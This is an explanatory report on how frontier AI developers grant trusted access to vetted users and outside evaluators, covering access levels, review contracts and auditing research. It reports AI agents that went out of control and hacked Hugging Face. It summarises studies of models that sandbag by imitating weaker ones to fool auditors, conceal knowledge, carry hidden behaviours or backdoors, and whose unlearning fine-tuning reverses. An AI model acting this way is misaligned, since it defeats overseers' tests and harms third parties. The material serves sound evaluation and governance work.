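# Trusted access and outside review of frontier AI models: who gets in, on what terms, and who is left out

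## Two kinds of special access to AI models

Companies that develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, sell access to the public and give some outsiders additional access. Some of these outsiders test a model for danger, usually before its release. Others, mostly security teams and life scientists, pass a check of identity and purpose and then use a version of the model with fewer restrictions. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. For the most part, each developer sets its own rules and decides who gets special access.

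### How a developer keeps control of its model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further to change its behavior. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. These models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls.

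That service usually takes two forms. In a chat product, such as ChatGPT, a person types into a web page or an app and reads the reply. With an application programming interface (API), a customer's program sends text to the servers that run the model and receives the output, and the developer charges by the amount of text sent and received. In both cases the user sees only the model's output. The developer knows which account sent each request, and can scan the traffic for signs of misuse, cap the number of requests, and close the account.

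Developers also build safeguards by training models to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. A request that triggers a classifier goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, expecting them to catch some harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

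On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A developer that keeps control of the weights can train one model and then set how much of it each customer can use. This would not work with an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can run it without the classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing.

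### Reviewers and users

Reviewer access lets an outsider test or inspect a model. Three outside organisations tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and Frontier Design. AISI is a British government body that looks for dangers such as a model helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing agreements with developers and, since 2025, a mandate centred on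 national security.

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular belong to a small group of independent evaluators. METR measures, among other things, how much substantial work a model can do by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. When an organisation tests a model that it did not build, the test is called a third-party evaluation. People without an agreement with the developer can still test the public product at their own risk. Some of them want a safe harbour, which is a promise from the developer not to sue or suspend people who do good-faith safety research.

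User access lets outsiders do work with a model. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had withheld from the public, so they could scan their own code for flaws. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. A trusted-access programme is a standing scheme of this sort that takes applications and gives vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations with a security or biomedical purpose to apply for Mythos on those terms.

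Users and reviewers need different kinds of access to a model. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla has used Mythos 5.2 to look for bugs in its Firefox browser. For that, Mozilla needs a model that will answer questions about exploitable code, but it doesn't need to know how Anthropic trained the model. A reviewer has to reach a judgement about the model that other people can rely on, and the model's answers alone may not be enough. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests; a way to turn the other safeguards on and off; the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples); and regular talks with the developer's own testers, including access to their internal results.

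Black-box access lets an outsider see only a model's outputs. Grey-box access lets them view or adjust some of its internals, and white-box access extends this to all of them, including the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines this scale with the amount of information a reviewer gets and proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. A vetted user normally has only black-box access, however many safeguards the developer removes.

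The two are still easy to confuse. The same company grants both kinds of access, often for the same model and within weeks of each other, and an evaluator with a helpful-only version and a vetted security team may both be using a model without its usual restraints. The terms add to the confusion. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, an "identity and trust-based framework" for getting stronger cyber capabilities to verified defenders, and Anthropic also speaks of a trusted access program. A trusted execution environment, however, is hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which code it runs and keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. It interests engineers who want to make deep reviews safer, and it involves no vetting of people.

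Launch announcements make the two kinds of access even harder to tell apart. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 included remarks from customers who had early access and ran their own tests to see whether the model was good at their work. Anthropic chose which remarks to print. These remarks are useful to buyers, but they are not a third-party evaluation of the model's dangers.

### Governments as a third case

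In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Louise Marie Hurel sorts special access by who receives it, and lists governments alongside independent evaluators and cyber defenders. A June 2026 White House executive order prompted the commentary. Under the order, developers would voluntarily let the US government preview certain models before release and before any "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models count.

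A government body can be an ordinary reviewer. AISI, for example, tests models by agreement with their developers and has published some of its results. Hurel worries about a state claiming the right to see a model first, under criteria that outsiders cannot read. The European Union's AI Office may also demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them, but under published articles of the EU's AI Act.

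Outsiders can't easily tell whether a preview under the American order amounts to reviewing a model or using it. Hurel asks whether the access covers only the capability under assessment or is open-ended, and whether the developer can revoke it, and finds no answer. She objects that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political designations used where a technical description is needed. Her objection seems right, and it applies well beyond governments. The phrase "trusted access" indicates that someone passed a check, but not what they can then do with the model.

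### Structured access: between publishing and secrecy

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the idea behind all these arrangements. AI researchers at the time were debating "publication norms", or which models, code and findings to publish and which to hold back. OpenAI had given them a test case in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, small versions first, out of concern that people would use the full one for disinformation. Shevlane thought the debate was too narrow, because sharing only some of the know-how behind a dual-use technology, one with both good and harmful uses, doesn't make it safe. If a developer shares too little, people can't use the technology, and if it shares enough for them to use it, they can do anything with it.

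His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code for producing text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online. A developer also cannot take back a published file or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane's solution relies on a model being both information and a tool. People can read and copy its weights, and they can also use it, for example to write the end of an essay. A developer can let people use the model while keeping the weights private. This requires use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting round the rules by altering the model or building their own. The second kind includes query limits, because with enough queries a user could train a new model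 on the original's answers.

An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case.

Shevlane's chapter already described both kinds of special access. He wrote that a developer could offer different tiers of access to different types of user. OpenAI has since moved that way. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. For reviewers, Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager,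 2023) drew on earlier studies and interviews with AI researchers. It found that lack of access frequently limits research and that the access needed varies greatly between research areas. It recommended a dedicated "research API".

Shevlane raised the objection that structured access centralises power in developers' hands. He answered that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so it does not make the technology democratic in the political sense. He added that wide availability does not necessarily help the weak. His crude analogy was that handcuffs are most useful to police officers, who have the legal authority to make arrests, however many other people can get a pair. These are reasons to doubt publication as a remedy for this centralisation, but they do not show that developers will choose well who gets access. Shevlane looked to governments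 or independent bodies to set standards for that.

Such standards are still patchy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) notes that outside access, often black-box only, remains at the developer's discretion. Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 supports this. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR did test that generation of models, according to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with them. Two months later, AISI was among the testers of the next generation.

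### Why more access is both better and riskier

Deeper access makes a reviewer's findings more accurate. A reviewer who can test only the public product may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill when a filter is just blocking the request. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and fuller information make such misses rarer and also help evaluators avoid overstating dangers. But a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, to help with a cyberattack. Even modest technical access can leak trade secrets. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, a measure of the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, and a skilled evaluator can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

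Special access lets users do work that the safeguards would otherwise block, but that work can itself be dangerous. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the finder then repairs it or exploits it. Biology has this problem too. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a gene therapy task, predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and the model beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. That skill could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with broad safeguards, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model and planned to exempt a small number of vetted researchers.

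A developer that catches a vetted user breaking the rules can close the account, but it cannot take back stolen weights, and the thief can strip out their safeguards. Structured access reduces the risk of theft because the weights stay on the developer's servers, but it still depends on the people who hold the credentials. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access the company had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as perhaps the most significant of several incidents at the company that spring.

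Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each visitor opened. They add that companies often invite outside assessors when no law requires it, and take this as a sign that the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. But this is weak evidence about the drawbacks of white-box access, because the access companies now volunteer is mostly shallow and brief. Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting stalemate, in which developers withhold access for fear of leaks and evaluators then lack the information they need for a sound assessment.

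## Levels of access for outside reviewers

Developers and evaluators can't easily agree on how much access is enough when "access" can mean anything from a chat window to a copy of the model's weights. To standardize the terms, Charnock and colleagues reviewed companies' evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models. They divided access into three components: what a reviewer can do with the model, what the developer tells the reviewer about it, and how much time the reviewer gets. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another. The scheme covers only tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

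### What the reviewer can do with the model

A reviewer with no access before release has to test the public product, with its filters on. The product's cap on requests may also keep the reviewer from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. By the time the reviewer finds a danger, the public already has the model.

The simplest improvement is sampling, which means sending prompts to the unreleased model and reading its outputs. This lets the reviewer find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it or delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues also count other features as black-box access, including a helpful-only version, copies of the model saved at different points in training, and the option to turn the filters on or off. With the filters off, a reviewer can measure what the model would do for somebody who bypassed them. Comparing this with the results when the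 filters are on shows how much protection they give.

Reviewers can also be given access to the chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. A wrong answer to a chemistry question looks the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it, and the chain of thought can help a reviewer tell which. It isn't a reliable record, though. When asked to explain a decision, language models often give an explanation that doesn't match how they reached it.

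A reviewer who can see a model's log-probabilities has grey-box access. With sampling alone, the reviewer has to repeat a question many times to learn how often the model gives each answer. Log-probabilities show the odds directly, so the reviewer gets a steadier estimate from fewer runs. Fine-tuning access lets the reviewer check whether the model still has a skill that the developer trained it not to show. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the reviewer can also check what customers could make the model do.

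White-box access lets a reviewer study the rest of the model's workings, including its activations, gradients and weights. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an input. A reviewer with full access to them can look for patterns that go with deception, for example, and can change the activations to see how the output changes. Gradients show how a small change to any of the model's numbers would affect a chosen result, so the reviewer can search for failures systematically instead of guessing at prompts. The reviewer can also run any analysis on the weights, including tests that the developer did not think to offer.

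People use the labels inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. A developer that reports giving "grey-box access" therefore hasn't made clear whether reviewers could fine-tune the model, which matters a great deal.

### What the reviewer knows, and for how long

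Charnock and colleagues sort information about a model into four kinds, the first of which concerns training data. A reviewer who knows which topics the developer filtered out, and how much dual-use material got through, can guess what the model may have learned and test for it. A reviewer without such facts can easily explain a result wrongly. Bucknall and Trager describe a published study whose author assumed that the developer had trained the model on human feedback. The author later learned from several credible sources that it had not, which made the study's explanations irrelevant.

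Information about deployment covers the software and instructions around the model. Reviewers who see the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text, can tell whether the model declined a question because of an instruction or because it didn't know the answer. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and calls it repeatedly, can change performance a lot even when the model stays the same. A reviewer whose scaffolding is worse than the customers' will underestimate what the product can do.

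A developer can also share its own test results, from a single sentence to a full archive. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The statement was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full reports and transcripts, a reviewer could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and whether the company had tested the model only with its safeguards on.

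Finally, developers can give reviewers details of the safeguards. A reviewer who knows a filter's design and error rates can focus on where it is likely to fail. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers to test, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores.

What reviewers can do with their access also depends on how much time they have. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

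Charnock and colleagues think that reviewers with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, using tests they already have. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, build scaffolding, and rerun whatever failed. Long reviews take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the review, so that the reviewer has tested a version nobody will use.

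The components of access only partly make up for each other. Log-probabilities can compensate for a short review because the reviewer needs fewer runs, but extra documents don't help if nobody has time to read them. Some flaws, such as backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a secret trigger is in the prompt), are very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a reviewer who has the whole training dataset.

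### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three components into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs before release, chain of thought, helpful-only version, training checkpoints, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning on the reviewer's data, control of sampling settings, log-probabilities, filter scores | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
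| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the company's statements about its own tests, design and performance of filters | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Adds breakdown of datasets, scaffolding design, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
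| When it suits | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change in capabilities, a release that depends on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is an interpretation. The Code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access and names three standards that could count as appropriate, but it doesn't specify what access each involves. Best practice means the techniques that model providers accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The state of the art is the forefront of research and technology, and more innovative techniques go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues filled in the details partly from other clauses of the Code. For example, the Code says that outsiders who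 monitor a model after release should get the version with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues reason that reviewers before release need the same access, since the security risk is about the same.

Charnock and colleagues rely on precedent for AL2. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning on custom data and log-probabilities, and the government institutes have seen classifier scores. These precedents come from different services and years, so they show that developers can supply each part, but not that any reviewer has had all the parts together. Still, Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "clearly within reach" because they expect ordinary legal and technical safeguards to handle the added risk. They place AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

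The scheme gives AL1 reviewers the same 20 business days as AL2 reviewers, even though Charnock and colleagues write that AL1 reviewers lack the time to design their own tests. The reviewers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than a week, so a real review of a leading model can fall short of even the lowest level. The advice on when to use each level is somewhat circular, because a developer has to judge how capable a model is in order to choose how deeply outsiders may examine it. A shallow review that finds nothing will then seem to confirm a low estimate. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public information and that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and they expect the levels to change as practice does.

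In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied what access researchers use by classifying 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Almost every paper involved sampling. Nearly three quarters of the papers on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, also involved fine-tuning. Interpretability papers, which try to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, relied most on inspecting and changing those internals. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models used only an API, while none of the 25 interpretability papers did.

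Seven of the interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that access largely determined which projects they could take on. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API close to AL2, with output probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, and more information about the model. They also asked developers to keep old versions available, which the access levels don't cover. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat a reviewer's tests on it.

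Their study also suggests that a single ladder of access levels doesn't quite fit what researchers need. Someone studying how abilities emerge as models grow needs a family of models of different sizes, but may only need to sample from each. Someone studying a model's internals may need AL3's access to the model but little of the information about safeguards that comes with that level. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting a developer choose a different level for each component.

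### Looking for a rare answer

Log-probabilities can help reviewers detect harmful answers that are too rare to show up reliably in sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question once in 10,000 tries, and a reviewer with black-box access asks the question 1,000 times. The chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to ask that one question about 30,000 times. If the public asks the question a million times, the model will give about 100 harmful answers.

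If a reviewer samples 1,000 answers and all are harmless, the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate of 0.01%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the general rule that when an output's probability is well below 1/n, a tester who draws n samples will almost always see no cases of it, and so can't tell a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

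Each log-probability covers one token, or piece of text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If a harmful answer has five tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.0001. A reviewer with log-probabilities can calculate this from a single pass through the model.

For this calculation, the reviewer needs an interface that scores any text they supply. Some interfaces score only the text the model produced or a few of the most likely next tokens, and a rare answer may never appear among those tokens.

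The reviewer also has to know which answer to look for. The calculation gives the probability of one exact wording, but a model could phrase the same instructions in many ways, so the figure is only a minimum for the probability that the model gives them at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes this problem in tests of whether Anthropic's models would explain how to make dangerous substances. Scoring one fixed sentence took little compute, but the result might not reflect how likely the model was to say something useful. Repeated sampling measured that likelihood more closely but took far more compute.

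Jones and colleagues also partly addressed the problem of scale by extrapolating from the riskiest questions in a small test to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those people will ask after release.

A reviewer with access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of a harmful answer without knowing its exact wording, but still needs a way to recognise the harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the activations of open-weight models so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the adjusted models, and corrected mathematically for the adjustment. They could estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 with 500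 samples.

Their results also show that a single try can be misleading. When they took one answer to each of 313 harmful questions, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 tries per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many tries. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of questions as having a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%, which suggests that this grader made mistakes less often than that.

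### Does deeper access change the findings?

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only black-box access and some documentation from the developer. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could find failures but could not show that there were none, because no finite number of tests covers every possible input. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

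Casper and colleagues' main example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. A black-box reviewer can only collect the model's answers and look for political bias. A reviewer who can see the model's activations could train a classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the reviewer has better evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics, although a more capable classifier might still succeed. Casper and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to analyse a large model thoroughly in this way, so their case for the limits of black-box testing was stronger than their case for what would replace it.

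Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of the argument experimentally in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make one open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, "unlearn" hazardous biology, meaning that they trained it to lose that knowledge while keeping its other abilities. This gave them 65 models, including one made by another team. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 tests. Five changed only the input, which a black-box reviewer could do, and six changed the model's weights or activations.

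The two kinds of test gave very different results. The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut its score to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best input-only test raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box reviewer would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best test that altered the model raised the score to 66%. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests matched or beat the best input-only test.

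The comparison might have been unfair to input-only testing if Che and colleagues had picked weak tests. To check, team members at AISI ran the institute's private tests, which the rest of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did as well as or better than these tests on 60 of the 65 models. In a separate analysis, the team tried to predict how badly a model would do under the worst input-only test. Adding results from tests that alter the model modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

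These results matter even for closed models, which customers usually can't alter. Nobody can list every trick that users will find after release, and fine-tuning gives the reviewer a cautious estimate of what the best trick might achieve. Che and colleagues compare their method to designing a building for several times its expected load. The estimate will sometimes overstate the danger. The evidence also comes from variants of a single small model, and in a parallel experiment on resistance to harmful requests, nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of test.

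### Where black-box access is enough

Black-box access, which doesn't include a model's weights, is enough to show that the model can help a tester do something dangerous. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests also work on any kind of AI system, carry less risk than deeper access, and accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was sufficient for many evaluations, though the researchers they interviewed wanted to study more than behaviour. Some also complained that it was expensive to collect enough samples for a sound result.

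Black-box methods have even beaten white-box ones at uncovering what a model conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A second model then tried to guess the secret. Tools that read the first model's internals helped, but the most effective technique in every setting was to write the beginning of the first model's answer and let it continue.

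Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger contest with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tools, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 51.6–58.0%. White-box tools helped with some models, but made no difference or lowered the success rate with others.

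These results don't show that ordinary customers' access is enough for a review. The successful tools relied on writing the start of the model's answer or sending raw text without the usual chat format, and a public service may allow neither. Even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. It helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and helped little with models that had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. The white-box tools did poorly partly because the agent often failed to use them or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise.

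*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests why the results vary so much. In its experiments on models with a planted bias, black-box audits were more successful when a model stated its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

Reviewers who can examine a model but not train it do badly at detecting deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest at AISI in which one team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those two. The reviewers had 160 person-hours, or roughly a working week each. They could read the models' outputs, vary the prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. The sandbagging models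 imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the black-box methods, which rely on outputs alone. The activation tools detected one of the sandbagging models, but also raised false alarms.

The reviewers then got 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct example did restore full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it was a poor way to tell which were sandbagging. A reviewer who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need to tell them apart, and can fine-tune every model before measuring it. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which they trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to.

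Fine-tuning, which is part of AL2, made the biggest difference both here and in the experiments of Che and colleagues. The case for moving reviewers from AL1 to AL2 is therefore stronger than the case for moving them to AL3, where tools that read a model's internals have given mixed results. Those results come from fairly small open-weight models, and researchers had planted flaws in most of them. Nobody outside the companies has published a comparable test on a closed frontier model, because developers have not given outsiders the access to run one.

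## How an outside review is run, and on what terms

How much access a reviewer gets depends on a private agreement with the developer. Developers write these agreements case by case, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the public rarely sees the terms. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a review that is better documented than most. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November.

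METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly sped up the building of their successors. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

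### Who picks the reviewer

Anthropic invited METR to conduct the review, though it could have asked a different organisation or nobody. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

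Developers can decide separately for each model whether to give an outside reviewer early access. Anthropic refused AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, then granted it for Mythos 5.2. A list of testers in a launch document leaves out anyone the company turned away.

Evaluators that hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, Rumman Chowdhury argues in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, thinks evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

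The same article has direct evidence of the pressure. In 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. Both stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

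METR's record with Anthropic is more reassuring. In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic kept working with METR and gave it more access that autumn. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and people would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it. A small firm that published a similar verdict might be more likely to be dropped.

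### Who pays

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. It is funded mostly by donations, and according to its about page, it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Updates* says it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AISI is one of its funders, and the EU's AI Office pays it for technical advice, so METR is more independent of companies than of governments.

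METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it used mostly for data analysis in the Anthropic assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's conditions for evaluators, meaning they should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether METR fully meets that condition depends on how much its work would suffer without the free models, which it describes as a significant resource. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, so readers can at least take the arrangement into account.

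Few evaluators could raise $71 million in donations. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Faculty needs paying customers because it is a commercial firm. If the company under review pays, the reviewer has an incentive to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

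### The contract

Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies impose similar terms on most firms they work with. The clause matters more in a safety review, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what a reader needs to judge the risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

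When METR assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Reviewers also have to keep secrets from their own colleagues. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for three unreleased models, and METR understood that the company used different codenames internally. This secrecy protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues who can check a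 researcher's reading of the evidence.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods. One of Reuters' sources said the talks covered whether company employees would watch the evaluators at work, and whether evaluators embedded at one developer would be barred from working at another at the same time. Either measure could weaken a review, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator confined to one company can't easily compare it with its rivals.

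### What the reviewer receives

METR's assessment consisted mostly of examining records. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for future models. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff. METR wrote that its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down had changed several times as more detailed information arrived, so it had little confidence in its current view that no serious bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months. A reviewer who got only the first batch of records might have published one of the earlier views.

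Some of the evidence was weak even with full access. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR found such answers hard to interpret.

Reviewers may also not know what data they are missing. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI reviewing the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had not noticed the gaps, they would have based their findings on a partial record.

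Testing safeguards requires different materials. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of voluntary work with the two government institutes. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. It also gave them detailed rules on which requests it prohibits. At critical times, the teams were in touch daily.

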